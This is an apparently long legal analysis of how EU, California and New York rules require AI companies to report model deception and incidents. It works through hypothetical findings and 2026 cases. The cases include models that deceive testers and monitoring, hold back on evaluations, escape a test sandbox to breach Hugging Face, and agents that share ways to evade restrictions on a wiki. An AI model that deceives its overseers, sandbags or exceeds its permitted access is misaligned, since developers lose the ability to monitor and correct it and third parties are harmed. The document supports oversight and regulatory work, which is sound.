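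Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. If it filed the first report on 5 February, the next would be due by 5 March. An incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, so a company that resolved the incident on 15 March would have until 14 May.

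The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The analysis must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. It reveals much more than the short statement that California and New York require. Interpretability evidence could be useful in this analysis, for example if the model's activations suggest that it represented the security check as not having run. A signal like the one in Finding A might then reach the AI Office as part of the explanation for a more serious incident.

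The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A company should write this at the top of the report.

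Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years. act legal explains that evidence of an incident's causes is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time the provider learns of the incident, so the provider needs to start recording before anything goes wrong. If the model is deceptive, those records need to include internal logs that can show whether its account is false.

### Applying the definition to the four findings

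| | Harm listed in Article 3(49) | Initial report under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Finding A (internal signal of concealment) | None | Not required |
| Finding B (deception in a test) | None | Not required |
| Finding C (deception of monitoring in ordinary internal use) | None on the basic facts | Not required, unless the deception led to a listed harm or hid a serious breach |
| Finding D (the same, with damage to a third party) | Probably serious harm to property | Required by Saturday 6 February |

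As in America, Finding B does not have to be reported, but the reason is different. Article 3(49) has no exception for tests, so no report is required only because nobody was harmed. If the model had broken out of the test and destroyed another company's data, the company could not avoid reporting it by showing that it had designed the test to provoke such behaviour.

Finding C can become reportable without any damage to an outside company's systems. If the model lied to monitoring about which files it had read, and those files contained the personal data of thousands of employees, the company might have infringed data-protection obligations. The definition also does not specify whose property must be harmed, so a model that ruined its developer's equipment could cause a serious incident.

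Whether the property damage in Finding D is serious depends partly on how the company defines the asset. If the victim's servers cost $40 million, damage of $5 million is 12.5% of the purchase price, well above the draft guidance's 5% threshold. The same damage is only 2.5% of the price of a whole data centre that cost $200 million. The servers are the more natural choice, since they are what the victim can no longer use. If the model deleted only data, the company might also dispute whether data is property, which the Act does not define.

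A signatory should not rely on either point, because a cyberattack falls in the five-day category. The five days start when the signatory learns that its model was involved in the breach, even if the victim takes another week to calculate its losses. If the victim were a hospital and the attack destroyed its patient records, the signatory should work to the two-day deadline, Wednesday 3 February. Freshfields reports that the draft guidance recommends an initial report if the signatory cannot tell within the two days whether a disruption is irreversible.

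Article 3(49) does not say that the harm must occur in the EU. A company whose model damaged only servers in Texas could argue that it is exempt because the Act's purpose is to protect people and markets in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in November 2026, it asked where the EU had been affected. The question shows that effects in Europe matter to the Commission, but not that incidents elsewhere are exempt.

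### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left an internal test and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in Lawfare that the AI Act covered this breach, but that future incidents may not be reportable (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, 2026). OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms, but that does not prove it was required to, since companies can also report voluntarily.

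The claim about the July breach is easiest to support under the Code, which OpenAI signed in 2025. The breach was a cyberattack, and the Code has no exception for internal tests. Under Article 3(49) alone, the claim depends more on the consequences of the breach. If the attack left Hugging Face with unusable equipment, OpenAI's models arguably caused serious harm to property. If the models mainly gained access and read files, the claim would need another basis, such as an infringement of data-protection obligations.

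The text gives stronger support to the warning about future incidents. Small changes to the facts could take a similar event outside the duty:

- The agents enter another company's network, look around and leave without damaging anything. A signatory should probably report this as a serious breach, but a company that had not signed could say that no listed harm followed.
- The developer has never placed the model on the EU market and relies on the exclusion for research and development.
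- The agents make a hundred small intrusions, none of which causes serious harm. The Code lets a signatory combine similar serious incidents in one report, but it does not tell it to add minor ones together.
- Staff stop the agents after they leave the test but before they reach anyone else's systems.

OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German developers' wiki. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the episode did not obviously meet the definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The Commission confirmed that it had received the report but did not say which provision it was filed under. Hennis suggests that the Code makes such reports easier by recognising that a report "is not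 an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny, so its decision is weak evidence of what other companies would do.

### Near misses

The last example in the list, in which staff stop the agents in time, is what the Code calls a near miss, meaning a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Some versions of Finding C would also qualify. Commitment 9 does not require a separate report of a near miss. Hennis counts three places where the Code uses near misses, all for assessing risk, but Measure 9.2 is a fourth. It requires the final report on a serious incident to include connected patterns such as near misses. If Finding C had happened six times before the model caused the damage in Finding D, the AI Office should learn about the earlier episodes, but only after the harm.

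GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Gomez and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would require immediate escalation of three events, whether or not harm is confirmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, exfiltration of weights, and loss of developer control. They compare it to the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox.

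The narrower proposal would probably cover Finding C if the model had used deception to take control of the software that supervises other models. It would probably not cover a false report about an edit to a sales dashboard. Regulators would receive fewer trivial reports than under a rule covering every near miss, but someone would have to decide when a developer has lost control, which is harder when a model deceives its monitoring.

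## Model reports to the EU AI Office

Findings A, B and C are unlikely to require a serious incident report in the EU, because none of them involves harm. The company may still have to report them to the AI Office by another route. Under Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, a provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Under Article 55(1)(b), the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. Those risks may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

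Neither provision requires the provider to send its assessment to anyone. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice*, signatories commit to giving the AI Office a Model Report on each systemic-risk model and keeping it up to date.

### How the Code treats deception and misalignment

Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of its model, however unlikely it thinks that is. The Code lists possible causes, including deception, misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and resistance to having goals modified.

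A separate appendix lists sources of systemic risk, including models' capabilities and their propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The capabilities include deceiving people, evading human oversight and recognising evaluations. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, "colluding" with other AI models, and using capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive. The appendix does not name hidden objectives, but a goal that a model conceals from its developer would normally be a form of misalignment with human intent.

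Each finding may be evidence of a capability to deceive, a propensity to deceive, or both. If testers told the model to lie, Finding B (deception in a test) shows only the capability. If they merely gave it the opportunity, Finding B also suggests a propensity. Finding C (deception of monitoring in ordinary internal use) is better evidence of a propensity because nobody set up the situation. Finding A (an internal signal of concealment) could also be evidence of a propensity, if the signal is genuine.

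The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". A single false report may not be systematic, and Finding A involves no behaviour. But a company would gain little by arguing either point, because the list of risk sources is not exhaustive and includes misalignment as a separate entry.

The glossary's example of deception is a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Incident reports in California and New York exclude deception that occurs in tests designed to elicit it, but the results of such tests are among the most relevant evidence a company can have for a Model Report.

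### Testing a model that may deceive its testers

Signatories must evaluate a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The Code requires them to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Qualified external evaluators must also test the model, unless the signatory searched for them early and found none, or the model is similar to one already assessed as safe.

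The Code does not require anyone to run a deception probe. A signatory could still fall short if interpretability became part of the state of the art for loss-of-control evaluations and the signatory never used it. That would be hard to argue on the 2026 evidence, since Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors performed poorly on models trained to deny what they believed. Even so, a signatory has more reason to look for something like Finding A than a company subject only to the American laws does.

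### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For loss of control, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must base the tiers on capabilities and may also consider propensities. A company that bases its tiers only on capabilities could therefore place the model in the same tier before and after Finding C, because the finding might show a new willingness to deceive rather than a new skill.

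The signatory must also allow a safety margin for weak testing and for safeguards that a model might subvert. Suppose the company's next tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of oversight-evasion tasks. Before release, the model completed 30%, and the company added a margin of 10 percentage points in case its tests had missed something, for a total of 40%. Finding B shows that the model had been holding back, and in a better test it completes 44%. That score is still below the threshold, but the same margin raises it to 54%, so the risk is no longer acceptable under the company's own rules.

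However, the company chose those rules. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin and a justification for the tiers, but does not set the numbers. A company with a generous threshold or a small margin could get the same test result and call the risk acceptable. The company has to explain its reasoning in the Model Report, so the AI Office could at least see it.

### What the Model Report contains

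The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risk, along with the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed. The Code requires several other items that could bring a finding of deception to the AI Office's attention:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with details of how the company ran and scored the tests and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities;
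- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any particular transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk;
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into systems;
- the limits of the safety measures, for example if training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later instances harder to spot;
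- how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- available reports from external evaluators, subject to existing confidentiality obligations.

Five random samples could easily miss an uncommon behaviour. If the model lied in 14 of 200 runs, the chance that all five sampled runs would be honest is about 69%. The requirement to provide particularly informative transcripts is therefore more important for Finding B. If one of the 14 dishonest runs changed the company's view of the risk, the AI Office should receive that run's transcript.

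The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The company must also publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, but it can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

### When the report is due

| Event | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| It releases a new model | Give the AI Office the report by the time of release |
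| Evidence materially undermines the justification for accepting the risk | Complete an update within a "reasonable amount of time", then provide it within five business days of confirming it |
| It deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update | Complete the update before making the change available on the market |
| Six months pass and the model is among its most capable on the market | Provide an updated report, unless an exception applies |

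If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days to provide a report or an update. The company must first send an interim version with the justification and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

An update counts as confirmed once it has the approvals required by the company's procedures. A company could therefore gain time by delaying approval, although the AI Office could object that the delay was unreasonable. Suppose a company starts new loss-of-control evaluations on Monday 1 February 2027 and finishes them 20 business days later, on 1 March. If management approves the update on 8 March, the AI Office must have it by 15 March. If the same finding had qualified as a critical safety incident, New York's deadline would have been 4 February.

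If the company submitted its first report on 16 November 2026, the six-month rule would make the next one due by 16 May 2027. The rule is a limited safeguard because the Code allows the company to skip that report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (its tools, access and permissions) have not changed. After Finding B, the company might argue that it had only discovered a tendency the model always had. But the company has a separate duty to update the report when developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, and this duty covers newly discovered tendencies as well as new ones.

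### Would the findings undermine the justification?

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. Whether a finding requires an update therefore depends on what the company wrote before release, so two companies with identical findings may have different duties. A company that assumed from the start that its model would sometimes deceive testers, and showed that its other safeguards would still be adequate, would have less to correct than one that wrote "our model does not deceive."

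**Finding A** will usually require more investigation before it requires an update. A single flag from a screen that flags one transcript in a hundred is not reasonable grounds for an update. Once a researcher has ruled out the innocent explanations, the company should extend its testing, because the Code requires signatories to assess risk continuously and look more deeply when the results warrant it. An update could be due at once if the justification relied on interpretability. For example, the company might have written that it would reconsider its conclusion if internal signals of concealment appeared in ordinary use. The Code's examples of grounds for an update include the occurrence of a condition that the company named in advance.

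**Finding B** is more likely to require one, because a model that deceives its testers casts doubt on their other results. Suppose the company reported finding no deception in 200 runs, and a better test now finds it in 14. Those 14 runs matter in themselves, but the company must also ask whether the model hid its abilities in the cyberattack or biological weapons tests that other parts of the report rely on. The new finding may add little if the model lied only after testers ordered it to and the original report already described this.

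**Finding C** bears most directly on the safeguards. Suppose the company justified the release partly by claiming that its monitoring catches 95% of the model's false reports. One missed false report is consistent with that figure, since the company expected to miss one in twenty. If engineers then search the logs and find 40 false reports, of which monitoring caught only 22, the true rate looks closer to 55%, and the company should update its report to the AI Office.

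This could be true even if the model was only editing a sales dashboard. In California and New York, the model's limited access would be a strong reason not to file an incident report. For the Model Report, however, the company has to consider whether it relies on the same monitoring for more dangerous work. If it does, the missed lies weaken the justification wherever they occurred.

The Code also lists near misses as an example of grounds for updating a model report. If staff stopped the model just before it disabled a hospital's computers, the company should treat that as a reason to update, even though nobody was hurt. The near miss can involve a "similar model", so an episode with one model may require the company to update its report on another.

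If the company concludes that no update is necessary, it should record why. Signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and provide that information to the AI Office on request. A note from 3 February explaining why Finding A did not affect the justification would be much more convincing than one written after the AI Office asked.

### What happens to the release

To update a model report, the signatory must repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code allows it to proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it decides the risk is acceptable.

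If the answer is no, or is likely to become no soon, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risk again before proceeding. For Finding C, it might first remove the model's permission to change security software, or require an engineer to approve every such change. It might not have to stop selling a chatbot without similar access. These are the company's own commitments, separate from the Commission's power to order a withdrawal.

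The Code is less clear about whether the company may keep selling a model while reassessing it. The company could argue that its original acceptance decision stands until it makes a new one. But the Code permits it to proceed only under an acceptance decision that takes account of the information it has gathered, and the original decision did not include the finding. Pausing sales fits the Code's purpose better, but it would be harsh if every plausible doubt stopped them for a month. A reasonable compromise would be to limit the riskiest uses at once and allow the rest to continue during testing.

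If the company retrains the model to remove the deception, it may need to finish another update before releasing the new version. It should also check that the training did not teach the model to hide its deception better.

A finding about one model can also affect the requirements for others. The Code lets a signatory company do less testing on a model that is similar to, or safer than, a "safe reference model" whose risks the company has already judged acceptable. If Finding C gives reasonable grounds to doubt that judgement, the reference model can no longer be used as one. The company then has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

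### Models used only inside the company

The company in the example cannot leave Finding C out of its assessment just because it happened during internal use. The company has already placed the model on the EU market, and the Code covers a signatory's own use. References to a model also generally cover all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so an unrestricted version that only employees can use is still relevant.

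The case is harder if the company's next model, which is unreleased and available only to staff, deceives the same monitoring system. Article 2(1)(a) applies the AI Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Placing on the market means making a model available there for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. For AI systems, the same article also covers "putting into service", which includes supply for the provider's own use in the EU, but it does not use that phrase for models.

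Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out two main ways in which the Act could still cover an internal model. The first is to read "commercial activity" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. Pistillo acknowledges that this reading strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that term and "putting into service".

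The second argument relies on Recital 97, and Pistillo finds it more persuasive. Companies usually connect an internal model to tools and files, which makes it part of an AI system. If staff in the EU use that system, the provider has arguably put it into service. Under Recital 97, a model built into its provider's own system should count as placed on the market once that system is in service. On this view, an internal coding agent available to employees in Dublin could bring the unreleased model under the Act.

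But the best argument on the other side is also in Recital 97, which excludes certain purely internal processes. Pistillo quotes this exclusion in a footnote, but it deserves more weight because the phrase "in any case" suggests that it overrides the rule about integrated systems.

Pistillo also relies on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which list a model being "used for internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market. The Commission's FAQ limits this to internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. With that limit, the example does not support the view that all internal use is covered. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the Commission will base its enforcement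 on them.

Much therefore depends on what "essential" means. An unreleased model's work is probably essential to the service if it reviews every software update that customers receive, but probably not if it only helps researchers summarise papers. Improving the company's next commercial model is harder to classify. The company could argue that no customer depends on that work yet, while the Commission could reply that the company could not build the product without it. The case for coverage is stronger when the model does a large share of the work on a product already on sale.

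If only staff in California use an internal system, the provider has not put it into service in the EU. But Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if a system's output is used in the EU, so Pistillo suggests that sending research produced by the system to a European office could bring the provider under the Act. That provision covers AI systems, however, and it is less clear that it would trigger the Article 55 duties for models.

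Two exemptions for research narrow the Act's scope further. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends once a company starts using the system internally, since that would put it into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and used for the sole purpose of scientific research. That should cover a small model that researchers train to lie to study deception, but it would not cover a general coding agent that also does some research, because science is not its only purpose.

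Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law to distinguish scientific research from product research. That law treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. Controlled conditions are a useful test for AI too, but small scale is less convincing because, as Pistillo recognises, the Large Hadron Collider is a large scientific project.

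### Models still in development

A company that intends to release its next model has some duties before release. According to the Commission's FAQ, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The AI Office may therefore know about the model long before it goes on sale, but the notification does not have to mention deception.

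According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*, the Commission's guidelines require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout a model's lifecycle. The Code of Practice expressly covers development before release, and allows a signatory to continue that development only if the risk is acceptable. It does not require a Model Report until the signatory places the model on the market. If a signatory discovers deception by an unreleased model in March and places the model on the market in September, it may have to act on the finding six months before it has to report it.

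The AI Office could learn of the finding earlier through the report on the model already on sale. That report must describe in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ in their capabilities and propensities. If the two models are similar, a near miss involving the unreleased one is also grounds for updating the report. California has a more direct rule, which requires large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

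### Companies that have not signed

A provider that does not sign the Code must still evaluate its models and mitigate systemic risk. It can comply by "alternative adequate means", but it must explain why those means are adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation. It has not committed to filing a Model Report by the day of release, or to updating one within five business days of approval.

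After Finding B, a non-signatory would need to show that it had investigated whether the deception distorted its other tests and had dealt with any new risk. Its own well-documented assessment could be enough, but a public statement that it takes safety seriously would not be. Until the Commission asks, a non-signatory may have no clear duty to report a finding that caused no harm, which is the main practical difference between signing and not signing.

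Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories when the Commission published its list in August 2025, and all of them accepted the safety chapter. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has the same commitments on Model Reports as the others but must show compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright rules in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The list can change, so a company's status in February 2027 depends on the list at that time.

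Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The company in the example makes its finding six months later, so it could no longer explain a missing update by saying that it was still setting up its procedures.

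## What companies reported in 2026

In 2026 companies had to apply these tests to real events. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and outside researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had misused two public websites. New York's act had not yet taken effect, so only California or EU law could have required the companies to report.

### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

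In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The models left the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI discovered the breach on 20 July. It published preliminary findings the next day and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

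According to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI must therefore have done so by 21 July, one day after its incident was discovered. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline would have been 25 July.

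One official added that the Commission would check whether more formal follow-up was needed, so this first contact may not have been a report under Article 55. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, but the date of that report does not appear to be public.

OpenAI probably had to report the attack because it had signed the Code. For a company that had not signed, the duty to report would have depended on the harm, and in July it was still unclear whether Hugging Face had lost any customer or partner data.

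### Whether California required a report

California, by contrast, said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported in September. KQED had written in July that the law did not require a report because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

Neither reason is accurate. The first leaves out the deception form of a critical safety incident, which requires no injury or damage. The second applies the exception for evaluations to the whole law, but it covers only deception. If a model escaped from a test and the loss of control injured someone, the developer would have to report it whatever the test was for. Even for deception, the exception probably does not cover a test of hacking like OpenAI's, and KQED itself points out that nobody told the models to leave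 the test environment.

The conclusion could still be right. Escaping from a test environment subverts a control, but the definition also requires the model to deceive its developer. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says that the agent tried to hide its actions but does not specify from whom. If it tried to hide them only from Hugging Face, the deception form does not apply.

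If a model hid its actions from OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI had to consider whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The models had just attacked another company without being told to, and OpenAI took days to realise that the models were its own. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off the filters that normally stop such attacks, so the episode revealed little about how the models behave in ordinary use. That reply is weaker for a company that regularly tests models with the filters off. State officials do not appear to have published their reasoning, so it is unclear whether they considered deception.

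It is also unclear whether OES received a report. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities but did not name them. As of early December 2026, neither OES nor OpenAI appears to have said whether OES was among them. The state's statement about the threshold does not settle this, because a company can report an incident voluntarily. If OpenAI had treated 20 July as the discovery of a critical safety incident, its report would have been due by 4 August. The annual summary that OES must produce from January 2027 may not show whether OpenAI reported, because OES has to anonymize it.

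### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted by TVN24 said Anthropic had already notified the Commission bilaterally. No public source appears to show that it also filed a formal serious incident report.

Anadolu Agency's report on the disclosure traces the tests back to April, but the Code's deadline runs from when Anthropic learned of the breaches. If it found them in late July while reviewing old tests, its notice to the Commission may have come within five days. If it had known since the spring, the notice was months late. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic among companies that reported incidents months after the fact, but that describes the delay since the events, not since the company learned of them.

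The argument for a duty to report in the EU resembles the one for Hugging Face, since Anthropic had also signed the Code and its models had also intruded on other companies. The accounts by TVN24 and Chen describe intrusions but mention no injuries or deception of Anthropic, so on those facts California's SB 53 probably did not require a report.

### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave tips for later agents. ABC Color reported that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents on 4,584 pages. Other outlets give totals of up to 18,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous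 decade.

The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

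The Next Web argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the Code's reporting categories, which is fair as far as the posts go. But ABC Color reports that some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. If any of them succeeded, OpenAI may have had to report a cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. Reuters' "weeks" presumably means at least two, so OpenAI would have known about the wiki by 21 August. If it also knew by then that an agent had succeeded, its report would have been due by 26 August.

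California's deception category is harder to rule out than The Next Web's account of the Code might suggest. Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that the edits showed agents exchanging ways to get round restrictions and mask some of their behaviour. If they were masking it from OpenAI's monitoring, they were deceiving OpenAI. The agents were working on evaluation tasks, but nothing suggests that OpenAI designed those tasks to elicit deception.

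OpenAI disputes some of the researchers' interpretations. It could also argue that agents sharing tips about test questions do not make a catastrophe more likely, which is probably true for most of the posts. Whether the posts about avoiding monitoring do so depends on what else those agents could do and access. A company that checked only whether the wiki had been damaged would have missed the part of SB 53 that concerns increased catastrophic risk.

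### Which incident OpenAI reported to the Commission

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the EU. On 7 September the Spanish news agency EFE linked an OpenAI incident report to the wiki, in a story Swissinfo published as *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Benin Web TV states that the report concerned the wiki, and Hennis assumes the same. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki.

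All these accounts seem to rely on remarks by Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier on 7 September. In EFE's Spanish version, he confirmed that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI, without naming the incident. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, agenti fuori controllo* reports in Italian that he confirmed "a report of the incident", which sounds more like the wiki. Both are probably translations, so the difference may come from the translators. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived, though the date would have helped to identify it.

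Regnier's statement would be true even if OpenAI had reported only the Hugging Face breach. Euractiv's account is somewhat more convincing because it came later and distinguishes between the incidents. But the Commission does not appear to have settled the point publicly, and Euractiv attributes only its information about RubyGems directly to a Commission spokesperson. It is reasonably certain that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. If Euractiv is right about the wiki, Hennis's example of a company reporting more than the law required no longer holds, although his argument that the Code makes such reports easier does not depend on it.

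### RubyGems

On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They said the agents had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

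A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. The spokesperson did not say that EU rules required one, though Euractiv's opening sentence can be read that way. The article also acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

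If OpenAI's version is correct, it had nothing to report. If the researchers are right, its duty to report depends on whether an attempt succeeded. A failed attempt would be a near miss, which needs no separate report. OpenAI would probably have had to report a successful break-in to the AI Office within five days. The Code requires only a reasonable suspicion, so OpenAI could not rely on its lack of confirmation if its own logs made a break-in likely. California's law would apply only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated greater catastrophic risk, or if someone had been hurt.

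The date OpenAI first learned of the activity is not public. Hennis notes that the Code's suggested methods for monitoring released models include watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. A company that used both methods might have noticed the traffic on RubyGems and the wiki before outsiders did, though signatories to the Code may choose their methods. GovAI recommends that lawmakers require more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions to the agents' developers and specify which data developers must preserve. Both changes would make disputes like the one over RubyGems easier to resolve.

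### Security incidents and misalignment

OpenAI said it treated the cases differently because the Hugging Face breach was a security incident and the wiki episode was misalignment, meaning that its agents had acted against its intentions. It handled the breach with a traditional security response. It treated the wiki episode like earlier examples of misalignment, which it had typically published in system cards or in batches.

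Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly. The company's conduct is consistent with a rule of notifying the authorities when a model has clearly compromised someone else's systems. This rule works fairly well under the Code, although it could miss an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. It works badly for California's deception form, which can apply even when the model never leaves the company. Finding C (deception of monitoring in ordinary internal use) is a clear example of misalignment, but it might be that no one would see it as a security incident.

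OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a process for handling potential safety incidents, which can be flagged by automated monitoring, employees, customers, regulators or the press. Staff assess each one's severity, investigate it, and analyse whether any law requires a report. The company's internal definition of a safety incident is broader than the legal ones, so a case can enter the process before anyone knows whether it is reportable.

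A company can miss its reporting deadlines if it first classifies an incident as only a research matter. Suppose an engineer finds a model's false report to the monitoring system and sends it to the alignment team as an interesting example. The team spends three weeks trying to reproduce it before anyone asks a lawyer. By then the company has missed New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline, even if everyone acted in good faith. The legal check should start when the case arrives, alongside the research.

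### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out rules for disclosing misalignment, together with its first six reports. The rules are voluntary, and their main audience is the public. OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*.

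Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still do not know and whether anyone outside the company was affected, and decide whether to disclose it. They assign the case to one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** the case needs little further investigation, and OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** the case needs more technical review, and OpenAI aims to publish it within 12 business days.
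- **Large investigation:** the case is complex, for example because it involves a third party, and has no fixed deadline.

If the company in the running example used the same rules and started counting on Monday 1 February 2027, six business days would end on Tuesday 9 February. Twelve would end on 17 February, or a day later if it did not count Presidents' Day. The fastest track would end after New York's deadline of 4 February and the Code's deadline of 6 February for a cybersecurity breach, but before California's deadline of 16 February.

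Legal deadlines are generally shortest for the most dangerous events, such as an imminent risk of death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, but under OpenAI's approach the most serious cases can take the longest to disclose. The company says the Hugging Face breach would have been a large investigation. Delaying public disclosure is reasonable because early disclosure could expose a victim whose systems are still vulnerable. That concern applies much less to a confidential report to a regulator, so a company should not delay its legal reports to match its public disclosures.

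The rules cover some findings that the incident-reporting laws leave out. Finding B (deception in a test) does not require an incident report in California, New York or the EU, but it would count as misalignment if the model had acted against its instructions. Finding C would also count, even if the model could reach only a sales dashboard. Finding A (an internal signal of concealment) probably would not, because the definition concerns behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a published report also explains how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. Neither American law requires that explanation in an incident report.

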